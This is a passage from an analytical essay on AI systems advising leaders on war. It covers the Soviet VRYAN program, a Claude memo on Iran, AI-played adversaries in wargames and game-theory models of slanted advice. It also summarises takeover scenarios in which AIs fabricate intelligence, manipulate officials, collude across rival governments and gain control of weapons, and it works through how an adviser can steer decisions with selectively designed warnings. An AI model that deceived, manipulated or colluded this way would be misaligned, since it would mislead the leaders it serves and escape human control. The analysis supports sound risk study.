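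The ratio may have been roughly accurate. The board's own reviewers cited American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the warheads they needed. The mistake was to treat the ratio as a measure of American intentions, and better data would not have corrected that. In the late 1940s the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a much greater advantage than it had in 1984, and it did not attack.

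The KGB was also collecting evidence through its officers abroad under Operation RYaN, which Andropov announced in 1981. In February 1983 it instructed them to watch missile depots, which made sense, but also blood banks and the activities of church leaders. The National Security Archive calls many of these very poor indicators. A Politburo member who heard about both the number and the officers' reports could have taken them as two independent warnings, although the same agency had produced both, starting from the same suspicion.

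It is unclear how much the program influenced anyone. The board found no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans from its results, and the program apparently had no connection to military operational plans. But the board suspected that a scientific-looking number carried weight with leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. A study published by the CIA (1997) traces the war scare to a wider belief in the KGB that the world was turning against Moscow, and the National Security Archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. This evidence doesn't support the claim in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) that Soviet reliance on software brought the superpowers close to accidental war. Andropov already distrusted the Reagan administration, so VRYAN's number would have confirmed an existing fear, an effect less dramatic than the one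 Blank describes but still harmful.

### Allies and stand-ins

An AI could estimate what each ally's parliament would accept, or which partners would leave if the fighting crossed a border. A government can ask its allies directly, but they often haven't made up their minds, and a government considering a secret operation may not want to ask.

Whether to join an ally's war is a decision about the alliance as well as about using force. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, a scholar of African conflicts and peace talks, describes testing Claude on one such decision after the United States had joined Israel in attacking Iran. He asked for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president, based on public material up to 26 February 2026, and Claude wrote it in about four minutes. The memo was to set out the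 possible outcomes of joining an Israeli attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader, including how Iran would retaliate.

The memo contained four scenarios. Claude put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10–15%, of a prolonged regional war at 40–50%, and of a stalemate that strengthened hardliners at 35–45%. It treated a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as speculative. It expected Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went.

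The most useful passage was about how American and Israeli aims would differ. Claude expected Israel to accept years of attrition, which the United States could not sustain with the strait closed and American soldiers dying in Iraq. It expected Israel to prefer the collapse of the Iranian regime, while Washington would need a successor government stable enough to keep a country of 90 million people from breaking up. It also said the two countries would have different target lists and should agree on whose list to follow before the operation started.

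De Waal checked that every source dated from 26 February or earlier, but this does not rule out hindsight. He wrote the question after the attack, so he knew which operation to describe. A model can also cite only early sources while drawing on later material from its training or its searches. He ran no second trial and had no memo from a human staff to compare it with. The probabilities are less exact than they look, because a prolonged regional war that ended in a stalemate with hardliners in charge would belong under two headings. Warnings about Hormuz are also decades old. Still, the memo would have given a president good questions to ask Israel's prime minister before agreeing to anything.

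An AI can also play another state in a wargame. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game about an Arctic crisis for fifteen defense attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) reports that the officers played their own countries and ChatGPT played Russia, following a prompt that weighted the interests of Russian institutions and penalised escalation. Wolfe concludes that such a tool could also test how well an alliance holds together.

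The AI did divide the allies. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged video of the boarding. Some officers wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. The AI also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing a 1974 maritime safety convention. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones, but the claim was plausible enough to start a debate about how to answer it.

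In other respects the AI portrayed Russia poorly. The outside experts thought it too logical and measured, and it never made a nuclear threat. It offered better terms on gas exports to Poland, though Poland buys no liquefied gas from Russia. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty in the prompt and partly to models' tendency towards reasonable, consensus answers. Nobody ran the same game with human experts playing Russia, so it is unclear whether the AI divided the allies any better than they would have. The officers decided by majority, whereas NATO acts only when no member objects, so the game probably understated how much trouble one reluctant government can cause.

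An AI simulating an ally would probably have the same weakness. A model that portrayed Putin's government as a tidy bureaucracy would be likely to portray a coalition cabinet the same way, even when one small party is threatening to resign. Allied officers in the room can correct the error, but a leader who asks a chatbot in private has nobody there to do so.

### Terms an enemy might accept

The question in ending a war is usually which terms both sides could accept. The CSIS Futures Lab has done the most visible work on this, mainly on Ukraine. It designed a tabletop game called "Hetman's Shadow", in which players for Russia, Ukraine and their allies bargain over a settlement. According to The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*, the lab gave a language model data from 45 experts who had played the game. It added specialists' answers about how much each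 concession was worth, media analyses, and a database of 374 peace agreements and ceasefires.

The project also produced a tool for drafting a deal, the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* sets out 20 negotiating items on territory, security, the economy and justice, and the user picks a provision for each. The tool then shows scores estimating how satisfied Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would each be and how willing to negotiate. A red line marks the least each party would accept. If a party falls below its line, the user can press a button to highlight the provisions most worth changing.

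Negotiators can lose track of how a concession on one item affects the rest, and a tool that tracks all 20 might reveal a trade nobody had tried. CSIS has also compared the provisions of Trump's peace plan with its expert surveys, in *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* Mediators might benefit even more, since their teams are small and have little secure analytical support. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* lists translation, combining information and monitoring agreements among the possible uses, but warns that the tools could damage a mediator's neutrality, confidentiality or control of the process.

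The red line is the weakest part of this approach, because a government at war has good reason to hide the least it would accept. An enemy who knew it would offer nothing more. The political scientist James Fearon made this incentive to misrepresent central to his *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Specialists can study speeches and past offers, but governments have the most reason to exaggerate in those statements. The database consists of signed deals, so it can show what settlements look like but holds much less about the offers that one side refused, which a negotiator needs in order to know where refusal begins.

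The lowest terms a side will accept also change during a war. CSIS's *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine* compares the American plan with the Istanbul draft of April 2022 and finds several provisions of the American plan more favourable to Russia, after three and a half years of war and more than 1.4 million combined casualties. A peace may also be held up by an issue that nobody thought to score. The Korean armistice talks stalled for more than a year over whether prisoners should be sent home against their will, an issue that an estimator who concentrated on the front line would have missed.

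General chatbots give worse advice on ending wars than a purpose-built tool does. IFIT, an institute that works on negotiation and political transitions, concluded in a July 2025 study that all the major language models gave dangerous advice on conflicts. A leader in a hurry is more likely to use a general chatbot than the simulator.

### Prediction, judgment and success

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay drew the distinction behind many of these doubts in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They describe AI as a tool for prediction, which means using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgment about how much each possible outcome is worth. AI does best where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, as when an army forecasts its need for spare parts. Decisions on war usually lack both conditions, because past cases are few and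 differ from one another, and people disagree about the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that human judgment becomes more important as AI makes prediction easier.

In the Ukraine simulator, the prediction is that a draft would satisfy Moscow. Whether a province is worth another year of fighting is a judgment that Ukrainians cannot get from a score. Prediction and judgment are hard to separate in practice, because somebody has already decided how much weight each item gets. VRYAN's threshold of 40 was a judgment about how much weakness the Soviet Union could tolerate, although it looked like part of a calculation. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before chatbots became common. A language model will give an opinion about aims to anyone who asks, and Claude ended its memo by urging the president to weigh alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage. This doesn't refute their argument,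 which is about what machines do well, but a leader can get a machine's judgment without noticing that he has asked for it.

Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics, discusses two moral tests in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026). One forbids starting a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and the other discourages limited strikes that are likely to escalate. AI seems suited to both because it deals in probabilities, and Renic thinks the danger lies in this apparent fit. In his example, success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Each goal has a different probability, and a confident forecast can hide the choice between them. In Libya in 2011, an AI would surely have predicted a quick NATO victory, and it would have been right about the fighting, but the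 state then fell apart.

Renic concedes that human forecasters have a dismal record. In 2022, Western and Russian experts widely expected Ukraine to collapse within days. His main example of false precision, the American reliance on body counts and other statistics in Vietnam, did not involve AI, which weakens his case against AI in particular. A good forecast might also make an overconfident leader less sure of himself. If Trump had expected the Iranian government to fall quickly, a memo putting the chance at 10–15% might have made him hesitate.

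But the percentage would have needed evidence to support it. A weather forecaster who says 10% can base that on how often it rained on thousands of similar days. Claude could count very few wars that began with the killing of a head of state, and none of them was against a country like Iran.

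## Whether advice can give more power than control of weapons

None of the advisers described so far could fire a weapon. VRYAN produced a number, Grok an answer and Claude a memo, and people decided what to do with them. Governments concerned about military AI have focused mostly on weapons. Erskine and Miller point out that the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 deals almost entirely with weapons, and they want attention to move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". Regulators look for harm along the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A system that helps a cabinet choose war is not part of a kill chain, though the cabinet's decision may start thousands of them.

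### The argument

A bolder argument concerns power. It imagines a misaligned system, and it has five premises:

1. National leaders and theater commanders consult AI systems about war.
2. Their decisions matter more than anything a battlefield system controls.
3. The advice changes some of those decisions.
4. A misaligned system would advise toward its own aims.
5. Nobody would notice in time.

An AI system could gain more power by advising the people who decide on war than by holding authority on the battlefield.

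Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together a chance of only about one in three. The premises are not independent, though. A leader who is easily swayed by an adviser probably also does little checking, so if advice does change decisions, an unnoticed slant is also more likely.

The premises about aims and detection do little to separate advisers from weapons, because a misaligned drone would also have to act on its own aims before anyone stopped it. Advice differs in the size of the decisions it affects, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that leaders' decisions matter more. There is already decent evidence that leaders consult AI. Experiments could test how much advice moves them, which way models lean in a crisis and who would notice slanted advice. Arithmetic can partly answer whether a leader's decision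 outweighs everything a weapon controls.

### Small shifts in large decisions

It is possible to put a number on leverage. For each decision a system influences or makes, take the amount by which the system changes the probability of an outcome, and multiply it by the difference between that outcome and the alternative. Then add up the results over all the decisions:

leverage = Σ (change in probability × difference in outcome)

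The outcome can be anything one cares about. Deaths are the easiest to count, and all the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a government has a 30% chance of starting a war that would kill 100,000 people, and its AI adviser's estimates raise the chance to 35%. The adviser has added 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 expected deaths. If a targeting system in the same army misuses 40 munitions and each kills two people, it causes 80 deaths, so the adviser has added more than sixty times as many expected deaths. Raising the chance of war by only 0.08 percentage points would have added 80.

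Other numbers reverse the result. If one model runs 10,000 drones and each kills one person, the drones cause 10,000 deaths, twice the adviser's total, and the adviser would need a ten-point shift to match that. This comparison depends on a single model running all the drones. If twenty companies each supplied the software for 500 drones, one misaligned model would control only 500.

Advice therefore does not always give more power than control of weapons. An adviser slightly changes the odds of one very large outcome, while a weapon fully determines a small one. Which has the larger effect depends on the size of the war, the number of weapons, and how often each is used. A leader decides on war perhaps once in several years, but a targeting system makes choices every day. If the system misused 40 munitions a day, its total effect would exceed the adviser's on the 63rd day, provided the army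 kept it in service that long.

The example also overstates the adviser's power by comparing war with lasting peace. If refusing to fight now left a 50% chance of an equally deadly war two years later, the decision would change the expected death toll by 50,000, and the adviser's share would be 2,500. Counting only deaths is misleading too. An adviser who had talked Truman out of defending South Korea in June 1950 might have saved a great many lives, but Kim Il Sung would probably have ruled the whole peninsula.

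An adviser can also use its leverage for good, saving 5,000 expected lives if it lowers the chance of the same war by five percentage points. According to the World Peace Foundation, Claude ended a memo written for Alex de Waal on joining an attack on Iran by telling the president that the operation carried "severe and in several dimensions irreversible strategic costs". The memo came too late to restrain anybody, but if advice has great leverage, that is a reason to want good advisers as well as to fear bad ones.

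An adviser that makes random errors will push some crises towards war and others away from it. Over ten crises in which war would kill 100,000 people each, these errors may largely cancel out, even though any one of them could be disastrous. A system that raises the chance of war by five percentage points every time adds 50,000 expected deaths over the ten. A small consistent bias can therefore have a larger effect in the long run than a large random error.

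### Weapons that reach political decisions

The arithmetic so far counts only the people a weapon kills directly, which understates its effect. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles draw two governments into a war that neither intended, partly because one vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot. If an encounter like that raised the chance of the 100,000-death war by five percentage points, the vehicle would have the same leverage as the adviser, even if it sank nothing.

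A weapon's effect also depends on whom it kills. The war with Iran began with the killing of its supreme leader. Forty munitions that hit eighty conscripts count the same in the calculation above as forty that hit a cabinet meeting, but the second strike may decide who governs the country and whether it surrenders. A targeting system that put the wrong building on a list could have that effect without advising any head of state, though such a strike would normally need a leader's approval.

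Even systems that only observe can influence national leaders' decisions. Erskine and Miller mention sensors that might one day find missile submarines in the open ocean. A government that relies on those submarines to retaliate could fear losing them and be tempted to strike first, even if no machine advised it to.

These cases support half of the premise. The vehicle, the strike and the sensor all matter because they affect decisions about war, so the premise is right that the stakes are highest in those decisions. But machines other than advisers can also influence them.

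### Harm without power

Harm means that people end up worse off. Power is the ability to achieve one's aims even when others resist, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. Leverage is how much a system changes the world, and a system can change a great deal without achieving any of its aims.

The KGB's VRYAN program may have made Soviet leaders more afraid of an American attack. If so, it influenced them, but it had no aims and gained nothing from that influence. MacArthur did have an aim, a unified Korea, and his answer at Wake Island may have given him more influence on the war than any other adviser had. Six months later the front was back near the 38th parallel and Truman had dismissed him.

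So the argument needs an adviser that can choose the outcome, not just make one likelier. The adviser would first have to know which way its advice will push a decision. That is sometimes easy. An answer saying that Venezuelans would celebrate their president's capture was always more likely to encourage a raid than to discourage one. The adviser would then have to predict what follows, which is much harder because the outcome also depends on the enemy, the allies and the weather, none of which an adviser to one government controls. If Grok had wanted a particular person to govern Venezuela after Maduro (there is no reason to think it did), encouraging a raid would have been a poor way to achieve that.

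Control of a weapon is more precise than advice. A missile's guidance system selects which building to hit, within its targeting rules, but it plays no part in deciding what the war is for.

Precision matters less for some aims. A system that wanted only to stay in use might benefit from almost any long war, whoever was winning. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025), tells a story in which an AI called U3 uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. U3 doesn't need either side to win, only for both to be too busy and weak to resist it. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. An AI with that plan would gain power by causing harm, but U3 also has hidden industrial bases and human helpers, and the war would be of little use to it without them.

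An adviser's influence can also become power by growing. Suppose an AI adviser tells a defence minister that enemy missiles now arrive so fast that air defence software should fire without waiting for an officer. If the minister agrees, a machine has gained authority over weapons because a machine recommended it, and the next proposal might be to let software strike the sites that launched the missiles. This is the best reason to fear advice more than weapons, since a drone cannot advise a minister to give it more authority.

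An AI adviser that recommends automating weapons may not gain power by doing so, though, because the new authority would often go to different software. If one company's chatbot recommends automating air defence, the contract may go to another company whose system has different faults, and the chatbot gains nothing unless the two systems share an aim. Ministers also know how to discount self-serving advice, such as an admiral's case for more ships. However, the chatbot's recommendation may not look self-serving, because many generals and manufacturers want the same thing for their own reasons.

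An adviser also has power only while somebody listens to it. When the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, it found another supplier, and any influence Claude had there could pass to a rival within weeks. Control of ten thousand armed drones that ignored an order to return would be much more durable power.

### Handing over the decision

Delegated nuclear launch is the clearest counterexample to the premise that leaders' decisions outweigh anything a weapon system controls. If a government let software fire its nuclear missiles, no adviser would have as much power as that software. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 50 million people. An adviser that raised the probability of war by half a percentage point would add 250,000 expected deaths, far more than the drones in the earlier example would cause. Software with authority to launch could raise the probability from almost zero to certainty.

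For smaller decisions too, whoever has authority over a decision has at least as much influence over it as someone who only advises on it. Advisers have more power in the first example only because governments give machines the small decisions and keep the large ones. The premise therefore describes current policy, which could change.

Policy on nuclear weapons looks fairly firm. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep human control of nuclear decisions, and 61 states supported a similar statement at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But these promises cover who decides, not what that person has read first. In the United States the president alone can order a launch. Erskine and Miller fear that in a crisis such a leader's role could shrink to endorsing computer outputs that nobody in the room understands or can check.

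Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described how a leader might come to depend on an AI's advice. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), his fears included an enemy obtaining a superhuman AI first, an AI refusing to let people turn it off, and models taking over by accident. He called the last of these harder to imagine but "quite scary". He asked what would happen if a future ChatGPT-7 were so capable that the US president could not do better than to follow its recommendation, but could not really understand it either. Following it might be right in each case, but society would still have handed over a large part of its decisions.

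This doesn't require a misaligned system. Altman said that society could veer off in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone", and his argument doesn't depend on the system advising toward its own aims. A president who follows every recommendation lets the adviser change the probability of an action by any amount. Advising is then the same as deciding, and the adviser has as much leverage as a launch system.

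Altman based the idea on chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he said, a person working with a computer played better than either alone for two or three months, and then the person only made things worse. The partnership lasted much longer than that. Deep Blue won in 1997, and in a 2005 tournament people using ordinary computers still beat some of the strongest machines playing alone. The more serious problem is that chess has a final score, so a player who overrules the computer and loses can see that he should have listened. If a president overrules his adviser and the war goes badly, he never learns how it would have gone had he followed the advice. Nobody could establish that a president "cannot do better" than the model, so a president who came to believe it would be relying on the model's reputation.

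Altman's account has since shifted. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he described to the economist Tyler Cowen a model that talks to the whole world and subtly convinces everyone of something, with no intention behind it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people hard to persuade. That is a sensible reply to the idea of mass conversion, but it is less reassuring about war, because an adviser that moved a stubborn leader one point towards the war in the first example would still add 1,000 expected deaths, more than twelve times the number from the misused munitions.

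In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman described a point at which a president can't do the job without heavy use of AI, and thought it might not be far off. He said a person would still have to stand behind the decisions, but leaders would spend more of their time supervising AI systems and judging how far to trust them. He also said that when he has an idea for a change of strategy, he asks OpenAI's tools before he tries it on a colleague. Altman sells the product he expects leaders to depend on, so his forecasts are partly sales talk. His account of his own habit is more useful evidence, though only about one powerful man. In his case, a model has already helped shape the idea before a colleague hears it.

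### A leader who doesn't listen

Advice that changes no decisions gives the adviser no power, however important the war. De Waal says he doesn't know what Trump's national security adviser told him about Iran, or whether Trump listened. If Trump ignored the advice, a perfect adviser and a treacherous one would have had the same effect on his decision.

However, few leaders ignore all the advice they get. A leader might disregard nine answers in ten but shift by 50 points on the tenth because it comes late at night, when he is undecided. His average shift would be five points, the same as in the first example, yet the people around him would honestly say he doesn't listen to the machine.

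A leader who refuses to use a chatbot may still receive its work from his staff without knowing it, as the officers who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship did.

Competition between advisers limits each one's leverage. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect different agencies to build or buy their own AI systems, so a president in a nuclear crisis might face several conflicting assessments. They see this mainly as another burden on a leader who already struggles to understand one system. But it is also a safeguard against a single misaligned adviser, because a president who hears three different estimates is less likely to rely on any one of them. The safeguard fails if the agencies' tools are the same commercial model under different names, because their advice would then be correlated.

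### One model on both sides

A model can raise the chance of war much more if it advises both governments in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war breaks out only if both sides refuse to back down, and that each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance of war is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If an adviser raises one government's chance of refusing to 60%, the chance of war rises to 18%. If copies of the adviser do this to both governments, it rises to 36%. The increase is three times as large, 27 points instead of 9, because raising one side's chance of refusing adds more risk when the other side is also more likely to refuse.

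If a single refusal is enough to start the war, the second copy of the adviser adds less risk than the first. The chance of war is 51% with neither government under the adviser's influence, 72% with one and 84% with both.

Having copies of the same model advise both sides may increase its power more than the harm it could do. An adviser to one side cannot decide how a war ends, because the other side has to agree. With copies on both sides, one could draft terms and the other could recommend accepting them, and the settlement might suit the model better than either country. The two copies could also do a lot of good. Much of the danger in 1983 came from each side misreading the other, and two honest copies might find terms that human negotiators had missed for months.

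It isn't obvious that the copies would cooperate. If one had instructions to serve Greece and the other Turkey, they might bargain hard for their clients. But different instructions would not remove a fault that training had put into the model, since every copy would have it. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to use the same model, because they have their own AI industries and good reasons not to trust each other's. It is more plausible that smaller rivals would both buy from the same foreign company.

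Two rival models might also reach an understanding without being copies. That happens in *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years of AI development that forecasters and AI researchers published in 2025. In the ending that leads to human extinction, an American company builds a superhuman system called Agent-5, and members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours every day. It plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals overcome their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. After a huge military build-up, the two systems propose a peace in which a shared successor replaces them both. The successor is loyal to the two AIs instead of the two countries, and it later kills nearly everyone.

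*AI 2027* describes its story as a guess and compares the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. As a scenario, it is a way of thinking the problem through and provides no evidence that its premises are true. It deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and suggests that the plot would still work if its fictional AI, Agent-5, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

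But Agent-5 has much more than advice. It does the company's research, directs factory construction and helped design the system that monitors it, and nearly every important person in Washington uses the same model. Without these advantages, a trusted adviser to the cabinet would be far easier to replace. In the story, people probably have their last real chance of keeping control in December 2027, when officials already talk to Agent-5 every day but the military has not yet taken humans out of the loop. That order of events favours the argument. But Agent-5 has most of its other advantages by then, and it later uses its influence to gain control of weapons. *AI 2027* therefore supports the claim that advice could lead to control of weapons more than the claim that advice alone would give greater power than such control.

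A later story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, starts with three dominant American companies instead of one. That is closer to the Pentagon of 2026, where officers used Claude and a version of Grok during the same war. When several companies supply a government, no single model receives all the information, though separate models with different aims could in principle still find a common interest, as the Washington and Beijing systems do in *AI 2027*.

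### Whether the machine needs to want anything

Erskine and Miller would reject much of this discussion. They agree that the decision to go to war has higher stakes than decisions on the battlefield, but they worry that leaders will hand over responsibility to a machine that only imitates judgment, and perhaps tell themselves that it shares the blame. They add that fear of future superhuman systems distracts from the risks of existing AI.

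If they are right, advisers could have enormous leverage but no power. Their output would change the odds of war without anyone having chosen the change, and the system would gain nothing from it because it has no purposes that a war could serve. Any power would go to people. Miah Hammond-Errey, a contributor to the collection that their article introduces, argues that it could go to the American technology companies that own the infrastructure, at the expense of the governments that depend on them. A company that could quietly adjust its model's estimates would know its own aims and control later versions of the model, while the adviser itself may be unable to do either.

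Their point about imitation doesn't rule out a misaligned adviser. The premise about aims requires only a slant that is consistent from one crisis to the next. A chess program can beat people without wanting to win. If training left a model with a steady tendency to produce answers that kept it in use, that tendency would affect leaders who followed its advice, whether or not the model thought about the effects. The tendency would amount to power, rather than a dangerous bias, if the advice changed with circumstances, pushing towards war when war would keep the system running and towards peace when peace would.

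Their objection is strongest against describing every bias in a model's advice as a plan. A model that favored war because its training data contained too many warlike speeches would favor it even when war was about to end the model's role as an adviser.

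## How advice changes a leader's decision

An adviser that raises the chance of war by five percentage points, as in the invented example above, must do so by influencing a leader who probably knows that advisers have favourite causes. Economists have two standard models of advice from someone with a stake in the decision. In one, the adviser gets much of what it wants without lying. In the other, it can say anything, and for that reason it may have no influence. The evidence on real advisers and AI systems is patchier than the theory, and almost none of it comes from heads of government using AI.

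### Slanted advice without a lie

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The title refers to Bayes's rule, the standard way of revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The paper's numerical example also applies to a war.

A leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a neighbouring state is about to attack, and he will strike first only if that chance reaches 50%. His AI adviser wants a strike whether or not an attack is coming. If the adviser tells him nothing, he never strikes. If it investigates thoroughly and reports honestly, he strikes in the 30 crises out of 100 in which an attack is coming.

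The adviser can do better by designing its inquiry to give a warning every time an attack is coming and in 3 of every 7 cases when no attack is coming. Over 100 crises, the leader then hears 30 true warnings and 30 false ones (three sevenths of the other 70). Because a warning is as likely to be true as false, it brings his estimate of the chance of an attack to exactly 50%, and he strikes 60 times.

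The leader may know the adviser's motive and its rate of false warnings, and striking is still a reasonable response to each warning, so he hasn't been tricked. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and still convicts 60% of all defendants. Bayes's rule restricts only the average of the leader's later beliefs, which must equal the belief he started with. His belief is 50% in 60 crises and zero in the other 40, which averages 30%. The adviser can't raise that average, but it can design its warnings so that each one raises his belief just enough for him to strike.

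A more cautious leader is harder to move. If he strikes only at 80%, the adviser can slip in just 7.5 false warnings per 100 crises, and he strikes 37.5 times. For a leader whose starting belief is below his threshold, the limit is:

highest chance of a strike = starting belief ÷ threshold

The threshold depends on how bad the leader thinks each mistake would be. A leader with a threshold of 50% thinks a needless strike is as bad as failing to stop an attack, and one with a threshold of 80% thinks a needless strike is four times as bad. The adviser can therefore also bring about a strike by changing how the leader weighs these mistakes. If it persuades the cautious leader that a needless strike is no worse than failing to stop an attack, it can lower the threshold from 80% to 50% and raise the limit from 37.5% to 60% without changing any estimate about the enemy. A staff that checks only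 the adviser's facts would miss this.

The leader gains nothing from the slanted advice. Without it he never strikes, and 30 attacks catch him unprepared. With it he forestalls all 30 attacks but makes 30 needless strikes, and his 50% threshold means he considers the two mistakes equally bad. An honest adviser would have helped him avoid both. Yet the slanted adviser looks reliable, because no attack ever followed its all-clear. Its 30 mistakes led to strikes on a neighbour that had no plan to attack, and those mistakes would be hard to expose.

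An adviser that aims only for peace can do harm in the same way. The leader who starts at 30% won't strike unless something changes his mind, so this adviser best serves its aim by telling him nothing useful. He then gets no warning of the 30 real attacks.

### How well the model fits an AI adviser

These results depend on strong assumptions. The leader and the adviser start from the same 30% estimate. The leader knows how the adviser runs its inquiry, reasons correctly about probabilities and hears from nobody else. The adviser must report whatever the inquiry finds, as American prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the accused. It cannot bribe or threaten anyone.

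Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an adviser must disclose what it finds. A chatbot has no such duty, but they prove that an adviser never gains more under other rules of communication. So 60% is the most an adviser can achieve with a leader who understands the situation.

A leader may not understand what an AI adviser tells him. According to Müller and colleagues, people who use AI in decisions on war often don't know in advance what they want from it, beyond the right advice. A leader like this is unlikely to have asked how often the AI gives false warnings.

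The adviser may also lack information that the leader has. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. In the war example, if the leader starts at 25% instead of the 30% the adviser assumes, each warning raises his estimate only to about 44%, and he never strikes. An adviser that is unsure of the leader's starting estimate has to leave a margin by giving fewer false warnings. A chatbot that a president had consulted every evening for a year would need a smaller margin than a new ambassador.

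Real crises also have more than two possible states. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post by an economist, applies the model to persuasive AI, and one objection in the discussion is that listing all the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. That is a fair objection to computing an optimal slant. But a leader often reduces a complicated situation to "will they attack?" himself, and an adviser needs to know only roughly how likely he thinks an attack is.

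A war cabinet may be no harder to fool than one leader. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to a group that votes, with an example that suits a coalition government. Suppose three ministers are considering a war that will recover one of three lost provinces, each equally likely. Each minister cares about a different province, and gains 1.1 if the war recovers it and loses 1 if it doesn't. On average each would lose 0.3, so with no advice all three vote against. If they knew which province the war would recover, two would still vote against.

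The adviser truthfully names one province that the war will not recover and tells the three ministers nothing else. The minister who wanted that province votes no, but the other two now each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes. Because the adviser can always name such a province, the cabinet always goes to war, and every minister is worse off on average than if the adviser had said nothing.

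A unanimity rule would have prevented this war. More generally, Alonso and Câmara find that a stricter voting rule can force the persuader to supply better information, though it may also lead the group to reject good proposals. Under majority voting, if a minister is outvoted by colleagues who have each heard something true and encouraging, the minister might ask what those colleagues haven't heard.

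### Why a known hawk is easy to ignore

A chatbot's answer usually takes no effort to produce and comes with no report of an inquiry for the leader to inspect. Economists call such communication cheap talk, and the standard account is *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

An adviser that wants a strike in every case will always say that an attack is coming. If the leader knows this, he learns nothing from the warning. His estimate of the chance of an attack stays at 30%, and he doesn't strike. The adviser would do better if it had a reputation for honesty or if a rule forced it to disclose its findings.

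A smaller bias lets some information through. Suppose the danger is rated from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the leader wants to call up 1,000 reservists for each point, or 40,000 for a danger of 40. The adviser always wants 10,000 more. If the leader took its reports at face value, it would report 50 when the danger was 40. Once he learned to subtract ten, it would learn to add twenty, and soon he could learn nothing from its exact numbers.

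The adviser can still inform the leader by using vague words. It can say "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The leader calls up 15,000 for "low" and 65,000 for "high", the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 30 the adviser would like 40,000, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by saying "high" below 30 or "low" above it. The boundary lies at 50 minus twice the bias. With a bias of 10 it is 30, and with a bias of 25 it is zero, so the adviser always says "high". The leader then learns nothing and always calls up 50,000.

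Even an adviser that wants almost the same things as the leader may slant its advice. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser agrees with the decision maker about which project is best but places no value on doing nothing. When the decision maker finds doing nothing moderately attractive, the adviser recommends whichever project will look best on paper, even if both of them would prefer another. A planning staff that had worked for months on an island landing and a blockade might likewise recommend the blockade because a president would find it easier to accept. Training a model on people's approval similarly rewards it for favouring the option that is easier to accept.

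These results imply that an adviser's bias has more effect when the leader does not suspect it. The leader who starts at 30% and strikes at 50% might believe that his adviser either always warns or is honest. If he puts the chance that it always warns at no more than three in seven, or 43%, a warning still brings him to at least 50%, and he strikes. If the adviser does always warn, he strikes in all 100 crises. The ceiling of 60% still holds on average across the honest and dishonest advisers he might have, but it does not protect a leader whose adviser is dishonest.

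Caution about striking also makes a leader much more sensitive to suspicion of his adviser. If his threshold for striking is 80%, he stops acting on warnings once he thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the adviser is dishonest. This protects him better against misaligned advice, but he may ignore an honest warning because of a rumour about the company that made the model.

A measured bias does much less harm than an unpredictable one. If officials had established that a model overstated threats by ten points, they could subtract ten. They would also have good reason to pay attention when it rated a threat as low, as they would when a general known for recommending war advised against it. Officials cannot correct for a bias that appears only in some crises unless they know which ones.

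### Five reports from one model

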